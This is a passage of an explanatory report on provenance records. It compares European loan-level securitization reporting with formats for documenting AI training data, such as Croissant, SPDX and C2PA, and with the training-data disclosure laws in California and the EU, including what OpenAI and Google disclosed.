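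Rule 193 requires sellers to review the loans in a deal registered with the SEC for public sale well enough to be reasonably sure that the prospectus is accurate. Rule 15Ga-2 requires publication of outside reviewers' findings for rated deals. Findings that leave out the loans that failed review can still mislead investors.

Suppose 10 percent of a pool of 1,000 loans have a serious defect. A reviewer checks 200 at random and finds 20 defective ones, which the bank removes. The final pool has 980 loans, including 80 defective ones that nobody checked, so its defect rate is 8.2 percent. In general, if a reviewer checks a share $f$ of the loans, and a share $d$ of the pool is defective, the rate after removal is

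$$\frac{(1-f)\,d}{1-fd}.$$

If the published results cover only loans still in the pool, investors will see 180 reviewed loans with no defects and could reasonably conclude that the defect rate is below 2 percent. If they also see the 20 rejected loans, they can estimate that about 80 of the 800 unchecked loans are defective. This estimate is valid only if the sample was random. If the bank picked loans it already suspected, the estimate will be too high. A dataset seller creates the same bias by deleting the bad documents from a sample and then publishing the error rate of the rest.

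### Loan-level reporting in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) had unusual power to demand records because banks wanted its cheap short-term loans. Many banks used securitized loans as collateral. From January 2013, the ECB required these banks to report on every loan in the collateral each quarter, in a standard format, and a bank that didn't comply couldn't borrow against those loans.

The template for loans to small and medium-sized businesses had 48 mandatory and 65 optional fields. Banks sent their reports to a central repository, the European DataWarehouse, which made them available to investors, regulators and rating agencies.

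Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017), in *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency*, tested whether banks made better loans once they had to report on them. Their sample contained 974,717 business loans made by 37 banks in seven countries between 2009 and 2014. About 13 percent of the loans were made after the bank had started reporting. The researchers compared these with earlier loans in the same securitization deal, adjusting for interest rate, collateral, industry and other characteristics.

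| Measure | Average for all loans | Difference for loans made after reporting began | Difference as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 7.00% | 2.01 points lower | 29% |
| Overdue amount, as a share of the balance | 0.92% | 0.20 points lower | 22% |
| Expected loss if the borrower defaults | 29.0% | 2.40 points lower | 8% |

For every 1,000 loans, that is about 20 fewer defaults.

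#### Did reporting cause the improvement?

The newer loans had less time to go wrong, because the data end in mid-2014. The result held when the researchers adjusted for each loan's age, but the economy and the banks' habits could also have changed between 2009 and 2013.

A second comparison deals with this better. It covers only loans made in the first half of 2013, by banks that were already reporting and banks that started later. The reporting banks' loans were 0.90 percentage points less likely to default, or about 17 percent of the average default rate for that period. This is probably a better estimate than 2 points, although Ertan and colleagues suggest the effect may also have been smaller because banks were still learning to use the information.

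Banks partly chose when to start reporting, since they had to report only if they wanted to borrow. However, the early reporters had more bad loans and lower profits than the later ones, so better banks starting first can't explain the result. The researchers also found an improvement of similar size among 24 banks that had borrowed from the ECB before 2013 and therefore had to report from the beginning.

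Banks might also have put their best loans into the reported deals and kept the bad ones elsewhere, which should have made the banks themselves look riskier to investors. Ertan and colleagues checked this for 11 of the banks using the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. After reporting began, one-year insurance cost 0.47 percentage points less and five-year insurance cost 0.55 points less. Compared with similar banks that didn't report, the five-year price fell by about one point, but the one-year price showed no clear difference. This is evidence against hidden bad loans, though 11 banks is a small sample.

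#### Why reporting might help

Ertan and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that banks had to collect more information, which they could use in lending decisions. Specialists told the researchers that banks had never collected some of the required facts and had kept others on paper or in local branch systems. Banks filled in an average of 88 of the 113 fields per loan. Among loans made after reporting began, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in completed fields was associated with a further 1 percentage point drop in the probability of default.

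The other channel is market discipline, in which banks lend more carefully when outsiders can compare their results. To measure it, the researchers counted how many loans other banks had made in the same year, industry and area as each loan. The improvement was 0.4 points larger for loans at the 75th percentile of this count than for loans at the 25th.

Neither test rules out other explanations. Careful banks may both fill in more fields and make better loans, and nobody could observe what the banks had collected before 2013. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that banks may also have learned from each other's published data. Outside investors were buying little, because European banks had kept about 90 percent of their new small-business deals since 2009. The study is therefore good evidence that banks lent better under a demanding reporting scheme backed by a powerful lender, but weaker evidence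 that they did so because investors used the data.

### Codes for missing data

A blank field is ambiguous. In the European templates, a bank that leaves out a fact has to enter a code that explains why. The codes would work just as well for a document's licence:

| Code | Meaning for a loan | Equivalent for a missing licence |
|---|---|---|
| ND1 | The bank didn't collect the fact because its lending rules didn't require it | The pipeline never looked for a licence |
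| ND2 | The bank collected it but didn't load it into the reporting system | The parser found a notice, but the pipeline didn't save it |
| ND3 | The fact is in a separate system | The licence is in the supplier's contract |
| ND4 | The fact will be available later | A lawyer is still checking |
| ND5 | The fact isn't relevant | The text is too old for copyright |

A field marked ND3 can be filled in from the other system, while one marked ND1 may require going back to the original page. The codes were also informative in themselves, since Ertan and colleagues found that loan quality generally improved less when banks marked more fields ND1.

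Codes don't stop banks from giving a false reason. In *Quality of loan level data*, Schaber and Thun (2016), who ran the European DataWarehouse, describe banks entering ND5 for facts that were obviously relevant. To catch such problems, the repository checks each submission in several ways:

1. Software rejects a file if it has text where a number belongs, a wrongly formatted date, a value outside the permitted range, or a "no data" code in a field that doesn't allow one.
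2. Further checks look for implausible patterns, such as duplicate loan identifiers, missing decimal points, or a borrower income of 0.00 for 80 percent of the loans.
3. Other checks compare fields with each other. For example, a loan described as secured must also have a type of collateral and a value for it.

A file can pass all these checks and still not be comparable with another bank's. In a 2015 survey of Spanish mortgage deals, 47.9 percent of issuers counted a loan as in arrears from the first missed payment, while 33.7 percent waited until it was more than 90 days late. If 10 percent of the loans in a pool were up to 90 days late and another 3 percent were later than that, an issuer using the first definition would report 13 percent in arrears and one using the second would report 3 percent. About half the issuers gave borrowers' gross income, as the instructions required, but more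 than a third gave net income or a mixture.

Some of the instructions were confusing. A field called "Foreign National" required a "Y" for borrowers who were *not* foreign. The ECB published more than 350 answers to questions about the templates.

These checks use only the data banks submit, because the repository usually has nothing else to compare it with. They would catch an impossible house price but miss a plausible false one. A hidden second mortgage, like those Piskorski and colleagues found using credit bureau data, could also go undetected.

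### Why the American rule had less effect on mortgages

Before Regulation AB II, which the SEC adopted in 2014, US rules required only summaries of the loans in a pool. For mortgages, the rule requires up to 270 fields of data per loan, 165 of which apply only in certain circumstances. Sellers must file the data publicly when they offer the deal and update it in later reports.

Private mortgage sellers have never made a deal under the loan-level disclosure rule. In a concept release, which asks for comments before any formal proposal, the SEC (2025) reported that private issuers had made no registered mortgage deals since June 2013. Sellers have instead used private offerings, which only certain large investors can buy and which the rule doesn't cover. The rule also doesn't cover the government-backed agencies, which issued 92 percent of securities backed by single-family mortgages in 2024.

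Industry groups blame the number of fields, arguing that sellers can't obtain or verify some of the facts and that others don't matter to investors. But the registered market had already collapsed, from $12.2 billion in 2008 to nothing in 2009, and had only partly recovered when it stopped in 2013. The SEC had proposed a version of the rule in 2010, so sellers may have been avoiding it in advance. Competition from the agencies is another likely cause. Sellers of securities backed by car loans also have to disclose data on each loan, and they have continued to register deals.

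Investors in private mortgage deals get some details that the public rule, Regulation AB II, would withhold. They can usually see a property's five-digit postcode, which may show whether the property is in a flood zone. The rule allows only the first two digits, because anyone could combine a full postcode with public sale records to identify the borrower. Private sellers limit this risk by making investors agree to keep the data confidential. A dataset seller could similarly publish a document's source but give authors' personal details only to buyers who agree to keep them confidential.

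### The case for fewer fields

Every field costs money to collect, check and update, and some investors make little use of the data. Ertan and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which investors had concerns about integrating loan-level data into their analysis.

Individual records are also less useful when a pool contains many small, similar loans. Suppose each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, independent of the others. The actual default rate will typically differ from 5 percent by about 1.5 percentage points in a pool of 200 business loans, and by about 0.02 points in a pool of a million credit card accounts. An investor in the card pool can therefore learn most of what matters from averages for groups of similar accounts, as long as the groups are accurate and the accounts don't all default together.

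Averages are less useful to a developer, who can drop or repeat individual documents.

Cutting fields may also reduce the benefit of disclosure. In Ertan and colleagues' study, both mandatory and optional fields contributed to the improvement in loan quality. Banks had completed all the mandatory fields by the third quarter of 2013, so after that they differed mostly in the optional ones.

### The rules at the end of 2026

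The EU made loan-level reporting a general legal duty in its 2017 Securitisation Regulation and is now reducing it. The Commission proposed cutting required fields by at least 35 percent and dropping loan-level reports for short-term pools of many small loans, according to a European Parliament summary. Orrick's *EU Securitisation Regulation and Capital Requirements Regulation Reform Proposals* (2025) describes a December 2025 Parliament draft that went further for private deals, which would no longer have to be reported to a repository.

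Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on EU securitisation reform on 21 October 2026. Hintze (2026), in *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum*, reports that lawyers expect at least 35 percent fewer mandatory fields and more use of aggregated data for pools such as credit card debts. The details were still pending in early December, and the reform will probably take effect in the second quarter of 2027. *New EU securitisation deal balances simpler lending with tougher risk controls* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the agreement also provides for EU-level supervision of the outside firms that check whether deals qualify for the EU's "simple, transparent and standardised" label.

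In the United States, Regulation AB II still applies. In its concept release, the SEC asks whether to remove fields, let sellers put sensitive data on restricted websites, or let them omit any field if they explain why. The SEC rejected the last option in 2014 because different sellers would disclose different amounts. The European codes reduce this problem by limiting sellers to a few standard reasons for omitting a field. On a page updated in July 2026, the SEC still described the changes as under consideration, and it does not appear to have made a formal proposal on mortgage data by early December.

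### Five tests for data records

The experience with loans suggests five questions to ask about any system of records for training data.

1. Does each field have one definition and a fixed format? A field called "date" could hold the date of writing, publication or crawling, and a developer who mixes them up may treat an old tax guide as new.
2. Does every gap have a coded reason? The system should also count the codes by supplier. If one supplier marks 95 percent of its licences "not relevant", someone should ask why.
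3. Does someone other than the seller hold and check the records? The checker should compare at least some of them with outside evidence, such as the original crawl archive, because a false record can be perfectly consistent.
4. Does a supplier lose something by not reporting? The ECB could withhold cheap loans, while American mortgage sellers could avoid the public rule by selling privately. A dataset buyer could hold back part of the price until the records pass its checks.
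5. Does each field have a named user who needs it for a particular decision? An engineer needs source identifiers to remove a faulty supplier's documents, and a lawyer needs the exact wording of a licence. If nobody can name a use for a field that is expensive to collect, the system should probably leave it out. Fields that the pipeline already has are different, because they cost little to store and may become useful later. Few people would have kept crawl dates in 2019 to help separate human writing from AI text, but developers now use them for exactly that.

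## Choosing a format for provenance records

Developers exchanging training data records can choose from about ten formats. Some describe a whole dataset, some list the datasets used to train a model, and others describe a single web page or image. The right choice depends mostly on what each record must describe and who will use it.

### Written documentation

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. A datasheet answers questions such as why someone made a dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Researchers at Google followed in 2022 with data cards, which present similar information in shorter blocks. *Croissant* (2024), which introduced a later format, reports that such documentation has become increasingly common. On Hugging Face, it takes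 the form of dataset cards.

Prose can record facts that a form has no field for, such as when a forum's moderators stopped checking medical posts. But software can't reliably act on prose, so when a developer merges two datasets, someone has to read both datasheets and write a third.

### Dataset descriptions for software

Croissant is a format from MLCommons, a consortium best known for its AI benchmarks. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and describes its files and columns in structured text that programs can read. Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (January 2026) requires every dataset to have a name, description, licence, web address, creator and publication date. Lineage is optional. A developer can attach it to the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, and the last option makes document-level records possible. According to Dublin Core, a metadata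 organisation, an extension for responsible AI also covers how people labelled the data.

MLCommons (2026) counts about 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed it in their dataset pages, and Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. But a dataset with Croissant metadata doesn't necessarily have useful provenance. A hosting site can generate the Croissant file automatically from an existing data card, and if the card doesn't mention a source, the file won't either.

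Version 1.1 can also express permissions as codes, so software can check whether a planned use is allowed. The codes can still be wrong. One example in the specification is supposed to allow general research, but its code allows only health, medical or biomedical use. A format checker wouldn't detect the error, because the wrong code is also valid.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote a standard for business data with eight groups of metadata (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). The standards body OASIS is now developing it further. Its committee, whose chairs come from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, approved a draft in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026). Public review ended on 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026), and no final version appears to have come out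 by early December. OASIS describes the committee's scope as labels for databases, tables and columns, which is too coarse for individual documents. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face has built the Alliance's framework into its model cards.

### Ingredient lists for software and models

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone finds a security flaw in one component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains that component. A list of datasets could help in the same way when someone finds a faulty dataset.

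SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for such lists, has had separate sections for datasets and AI models since version 3.0. SPDX's *Dataset* page requires each dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which is the one the dataset's maker stated, and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the author of the SPDX record believes applies. The distinction is useful for scraped text, where the stated licence may be wrong.

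The stable version of SPDX is 3.0.1. A release candidate for 3.1 came out in January 2026, but SPDX (2026) warns that it is only for testing and may change. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the candidate revises the dataset section and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The project's news page listed no final version by September. SPDX 3 is also the basis of a draft ISO standard. Many companies already use SPDX for software, but that doesn't show how many use it for training data.

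CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, began as a similar format for software and added support for machine-learning models and datasets in 2023. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a security guide, lists it among ready-made tools. A CycloneDX record can list a component's ancestors and mark a list of ingredients as complete, incomplete or unknown.

#### Sourcelume

Apache Sourcelume is newer and deals only with training data. It became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation in August 2026. According to the foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), Sourcelume adds signing and a public registry to existing dataset descriptions instead of introducing a new vocabulary.

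*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two kinds of record. The first covers a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence, and the project has tried it on DFM Mímir, a Danish training corpus. The second lists the datasets a developer trained a model on, with token counts and shares, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed.

A partial list of datasets is much more informative if it gives each dataset's share of the training tokens. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and lists datasets whose shares add up to 95 percent, readers know that 500 billion tokens are unaccounted for, about 200 times what Olmo 3's mix takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Readers who also know a dataset's size can work out how many times, on average, the model was trained on it, as with Olmo 3.

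Sourcelume publishes developers' claims in a common form at a fixed address, so that other people can compare and check them. It does not judge whether the claims are true.

### General lineage

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, designed PROV to describe the history of anything, and finalised it in 2013. The data model in W3C (2012), a late draft, has entities (things such as documents), activities (such as a rewriting run) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In a simplified version of PROV's notation, the history of the bean tutorial looks like this:

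```
wasDerivedFrom(T-77, W-104)
wasGeneratedBy(T-77, run-12)
used(run-12, W-104)
wasAssociatedWith(run-12, model-A)
```

A developer can also group these statements into a bundle and record who wrote it, which matters if a supplier's records turn out to be wrong.

Because PROV is so general, it has no standard terms for a prompt or a temperature, and each developer has to add their own. A pair of derivation links also doesn't show whether a document needed both sources or just one, whereas a provenance polynomial does. PROV can handle the simplest case, exact copies, by marking them as alternates of each other.

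Detailed lineage can take up a lot of space. Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* that in systems that process continuous streams, detailed provenance graphs can grow faster than the data. If each of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web pool went through eight steps, and each step took 100 bytes to describe, the lineage would take up 7.8 terabytes. Storing one four-byte run number per document, like those in the generation record, would take up only 39 gigabytes.

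### Labels on single items

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a format for attaching signed statements to images, video and other files, for example to show that a model generated a picture. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this to training datasets and models, so that a buyer can detect tampering. The signature covers a particular file, so it no longer matches once that file changes. An editing program can sign the new version and list the original as an ingredient, but a program that extracts text from web pages usually discards the statement.

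A simpler proposal would let web authors label text in a page's HTML. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, defines an `ai-disclosure` attribute, with optional fields for the model and its provider. An author could apply it to a whole page or to one part, such as an AI-generated summary beside an article written by a person. The attribute's levels range from entirely human writing to fully automated text that nobody reviewed, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* page. The proposal is still a draft and isn't part of the HTML standard.

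If authors adopted the attribute and developers' parsers saved it before removing the HTML, developers would have less need for detectors. But anyone could label AI text as human, and spam sites have an incentive to, so the label would be most reliable on text marked as written with AI.

NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishers, announced a 12-month pilot in October to develop the minimum metadata needed to track provenance when AI systems look up scholarly content (NISO, 2026). The project is mainly about retrieval. It should help publishers see how AI systems use their articles, but it isn't designed to record what happens to an article inside a training pipeline.

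### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a checksum like those in a crawl archive. If the hash of a buyer's copy of a dataset matches the published one, the buyer almost certainly has the file that the publisher hashed. But someone who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash too.

A signature prevents this. The seller computes the record's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this record. The buyer still has to make sure that the key belongs to the seller and that nobody has stolen it.

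Neither one shows that the record is true. If a supplier signs a record stating that people wrote all the documents, the signature will be valid even if a model wrote half of them. A signed copy of the bean tutorial would still give dangerous advice. But a signature makes it harder for the supplier to deny having made the claim, which helps a buyer enforce a contract.

Croissant makes file hashes optional, though it strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. Hashes are also easy to get wrong. The specification's opening example labels two hashes as SHA-256, but each has 32 characters instead of the required 64. Software that used them to check a download would reject the correct file.

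#### Checking part of a dataset

A hash of a whole dataset is no use to a buyer who keeps only a tenth of the documents. Instead, the seller can build a Merkle tree:

1. Compute a hash for each document.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and compute a hash of each pair.
3. Repeat until only one hash is left, and sign it.

To check one document, a buyer needs the document and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 9.7 billion documents, that is 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 kilobytes. A document can therefore keep its proof of origin after a merge, as long as the pipeline stores the proof and an exact copy of the original text. Once a model rewrites the document, the proof applies only to the original text.

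### How the formats compare

| Format | What it describes | After a merge | Synthetic text | Missing facts | How to check a claim | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Dataset | Someone writes a new one | In prose | In prose, if the writer mentions them | By hand | Dataset's maker |
| Croissant 1.1 | Dataset, file, column or value | Survives if the merge keeps the columns | For each document | Blank, with no standard reason | Optional file hashes | Hosting site for basic facts, maker for lineage |
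| OASIS draft | Database, table or column | Needs a new record | At most by column | Depends on final version | Depends on final version | Data supplier |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Dataset, model or file | Links to parent datasets | For a dataset or file | "No assertion", and lists marked complete or incomplete | Hashes | Supplier |
| CycloneDX | Dataset, model or software | Links to ancestors | For a dataset | Lists marked complete, incomplete or unknown | Hashes and optional signature | Supplier |
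| PROV | Anything | Survives if the pipeline records the merge | For each document | Blank | Outside evidence | Pipeline's developer |
| C2PA | Single file or dataset | Usually lost in text extraction | For each file | A missing label proves nothing | Hash and signature | Publisher and toolmaker |
| AI disclosure attribute | Page or part of one | Lost unless the parser saves it | Level of AI involvement | A missing label proves nothing | No built-in check | Web author |
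| Sourcelume | Dataset or a model's training mix | Lists each dataset's share | Through a dataset's chain of custody | Complete, partial or undisclosed | Signature and public registry | Dataset's maker and model's developer |

None of the finished formats in the table records why information is missing as precisely as the codes in European loan reports, which distinguish facts that a bank never collected from facts it holds in another system. A developer can add similar codes to any of the structured formats, but other companies' software won't recognise them.

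### One dataset in two formats

Suppose a developer merges 600 CC0-licensed canning guides from a food-safety agency with 400 forum posts licensed under CC BY-SA. Model A then rewrites 500 of the 1,000 documents, including the bean tutorial, T-77.

A shortened Croissant description might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "canning-mix",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": [
    { "@id": "urn:dataset:agency-guides" },
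    { "@id": "urn:dataset:forum-posts" }
  ],
  "recordSet": {
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "docs",
    "field": {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "docs/text",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "annotation": [
        { "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "docs/text/seed",
          "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasDerivedFrom",
          "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "docs.csv" },
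                      "extract": { "column": "seed" } } },
        { "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "docs/text/generator",
          "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasAttributedTo",
          "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "docs.csv" },
                      "extract": { "column": "generator" } } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The upper part names the two source datasets. The lower part tells software that two columns of the data file hold each document's seed and generator:

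| Document | Seed | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| G-12 | Agency page 12 | |
| T-77 | Forum page W-104 | Model A, version 2.1 |

With these columns, an engineer can find every rewrite of a forum post. But the empty cell for G-12 could mean either that no model rewrote the guide or that nobody knows whether one did. Croissant also has no standard field for the share of rewrites that failed a check or for the seed's quality score. The developer can add columns for them, but MLCommons leaves it to users to interpret terms from outside the format.

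Here is a shortened SPDX record of the same dataset:

```json
[
  { "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:canning-mix",
    "name": "canning-mix",
    "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
    "dataset_dataPreprocessing":
      ["Model A, version 2.1, rewrote 500 of 1,000 documents"] },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:canning-mix",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:agency-guides", "urn:forum-posts"],
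    "completeness": "complete" },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:canning-mix",
    "relationshipType": "hasDeclaredLicense",
    "to": ["urn:cc0-and-cc-by-sa"] }
]
```

This record marks the list of parents as complete, which the Croissant version can't do in a standard way. A second licence entry could give the concluded licence, for example if a lawyer found that some forum posts came from a cookbook.

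However, the SPDX record doesn't show which documents Model A rewrote. The 500 rewrites could include all 400 forum posts or none of them, and a buyer worried about careless advice mainly needs to know which posts were rewritten. The developer can show this by splitting the dataset into four packages, separating the rewritten documents from the untouched ones for each source. This works for small cases, but a dataset with ten sources, five generators and 20 licences could require up to 1,200 packages, since each source and licence would need a package for untouched text as well as one for each generator.

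SPDX can also describe every document as a separate file. The entries for a document, its seed and its licence would take roughly 400 bytes per document, or about 4 terabytes for Olmo 3's web pool. That is more than the 2.9 terabytes estimated earlier for a much fuller record in a compact table. Croissant avoids this overhead because it describes each column once and leaves the values in the data file.

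### How completely people fill in documentation

A format helps only if people fill it in, and many don't. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited more than 1,800 text datasets as part of MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* project. They found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70 percent of the time. Nierbeck and Goodyear cite this figure as a reason for building Sourcelume. The audit also found error rates above 50 percent in licence labels, so even a completed field may be wrong.

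Popular datasets have much better documentation than unpopular ones. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may improve their cards once people start using the data. The section on considerations for using the data was the shortest, at about 2 percent of the text in the most downloaded datasets' cards.

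Gaps in documentation add up when developers combine datasets. If each of ten datasets has an 86 percent chance of having a complete card, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten cards are complete is only $0.86^{10}$, or about 22 percent.

### Which format to use

For an internal pipeline, a developer should store the records as columns beside the text and use PROV's terms to link documents, seeds and runs. The developer has little reason to write Croissant or SPDX files at every step, since a program can produce them later from the columns.

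Croissant 1.1 is the best choice for a public dataset, because the main hosting sites already support it and it can describe individual documents. The publisher should include columns for the source address, licence, seed and generator, and publish a signed list of file hashes. The columns can also supply most of the facts for a legal disclosure template. A short data card is worth writing for known problems that don't fit a field. If the publisher also trains a model on the data, Sourcelume's training record is a promising way to publish the mix, but it is too new to rely on as the only copy.

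A buyer should put the required records in the contract, because suppliers can leave optional fields blank in any format. The most useful record to request is a signed table with one row per document and a coded reason for every gap. A buyer whose company already tracks software with SPDX or CycloneDX can add the dataset to that system, so staff can find the affected models if the supplier later reports a fault. If the supplier can't provide document-level records, the buyer should at least ask for separate files for each source, licence and generator. Then the buyer can remove one bad source without discarding the whole purchase.

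## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Two laws now require AI developers to publish facts about their training data. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI that Californians can use. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. Both laws require a summary of the whole pool of training data, but not a record for each document like the one European banks had to file for each loan.

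### What developers must disclose

AB 2013, now California's Civil Code section 3111, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and the collection dates.

The EU summary follows a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has more fields, but few of them concern quality.

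| Subject | California | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three ranges for each type of data |
| Sources | Sources or owners of datasets | Names of large public datasets, top 10% of domains the developer crawled, general descriptions of most other data |
| Share of each source | Not required | Not required |
| Cleaning and filtering | Whether the developer did any, and its purpose | Measures against illegal content and for respecting opt-outs |
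| Quality filters | No separate item | Excluded from the field on illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, with the purpose optional | Whether the developer used any, its type, and the generators |
| Synthetic share | Not required | Not required |

Olmo 3's first filters discarded about 85 percent of its documents. California's disclosure law would apparently let a developer describe such a step as "filtering to improve quality" without disclosing the filtering rules or how much they removed.

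The EU's size ranges are wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would cover both Olmo 3's final mix and a dataset one-thousandth its size.

Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Suppose a developer used Olmo 3's six sources, each as a single public dataset. The sources contain about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 279 billion if each document counts once. The developer would have to name the web pages and academic PDFs, but not the code, mathematical pages, LaTeX papers or encyclopedias, which together supplied about a tenth of the training tokens.

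The rule on domains also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that a developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. If the developer gets the same pages from Common Crawl, they count as a public dataset, and the summary can name Common Crawl without listing any domains.

The most useful field for synthetic data is the one for generators. Developers must name any general-purpose model on the market that they used, and describe other generators, including their own unreleased ones. But the synthetic data section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. A rewritten web page probably counts as synthetic, since the model trains directly on another model's output, but a developer might argue that rewriting is cleaning, and the template doesn't list rewriting as an example of either. A public synthetic dataset such as FinePhrase belongs in the section on public datasets, where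 the 3 percent threshold applies.

### Who must comply, and what happens if they don't

California's law applies to systems released or substantially changed since 1 January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer.

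This law counts testing and validation as training, as the National Law Review points out. A developer's summary must therefore cover its test sets, but the developer doesn't have to report whether the test questions also appear in the rest of its data.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected enforcement by the state through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to enforce it.

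The EU rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. It also covers open-source models. Small companies can list fewer domains, and a company that modifies an existing model reports only the data it added. If information about an older model is missing and would be too hard to recover, the developer must say what is missing and justify the omission. This resembles the codes for missing data in European loan reports, except that developers can give the reasons in their own words.

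The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the office will check only whether the summary is properly completed, and won't investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

Developers seem to have responded more to the start of enforcement than to the start of the duty itself. They must publish a summary by the time a model reaches the EU market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025, but the first version of the summary is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI dated its first summaries for two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, 29 and 30 July, days before the office could enforce the duty. It finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra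 the day before the model's release.

Japan's government took a voluntary approach and issued a non-binding code in August 2026. Developers can decline to follow it without breaking the law.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

A useful test of a disclosure is whether a reader can learn the share of synthetic data, the sources and the filters.

| | OpenAI, California | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (EU) | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family (EU) |
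|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic share | No | No | No |
| Generators | No | Three named, others described | "Gemini 3 family", others described |
| Sources | Broad types | Common Crawl, otherwise broad types | Broad types |
| Filters | "A variety of techniques" | Kinds of filter, without rules or thresholds | Kinds of filter, without rules or thresholds |

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all its systems at once. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at trillions of tokens. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) instead addresses the law's topics one at a time. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many companies to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make short, general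 answers the norm.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative. It puts the amount of text in the top range, above 10 trillion tokens, and names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators. The template calls for a list of domain names, but in that field OpenAI gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, and Google also gives only types. On the question of whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added an "Other" box to the template's "Yes" and "No" and ticked it.

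Some answers are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to old pages in an archive, but readers can't tell.

Knowing which models generated the synthetic data helps readers assess the risk of hidden traits passing between models, which happens most strongly when the models share a base. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. That makes strong transfer from the three named generators less likely, though OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. Google's answer is more worrying. Google states that later models in the Gemini 3 Pro family build on Gemini 3 Pro and that the synthetic data came from the Gemini 3 family, so some of these models may have trained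 on text from a closely related model. Readers can't tell which ones because the summary covers the whole family.

These summaries are still an improvement on what came before. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised earlier descriptions from OpenAI, Google and Mistral as far less detailed than the template. The blogger Maynard, who compares the EU summaries, had found them for eleven models from seven providers at the last update.

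### How companies score on transparency

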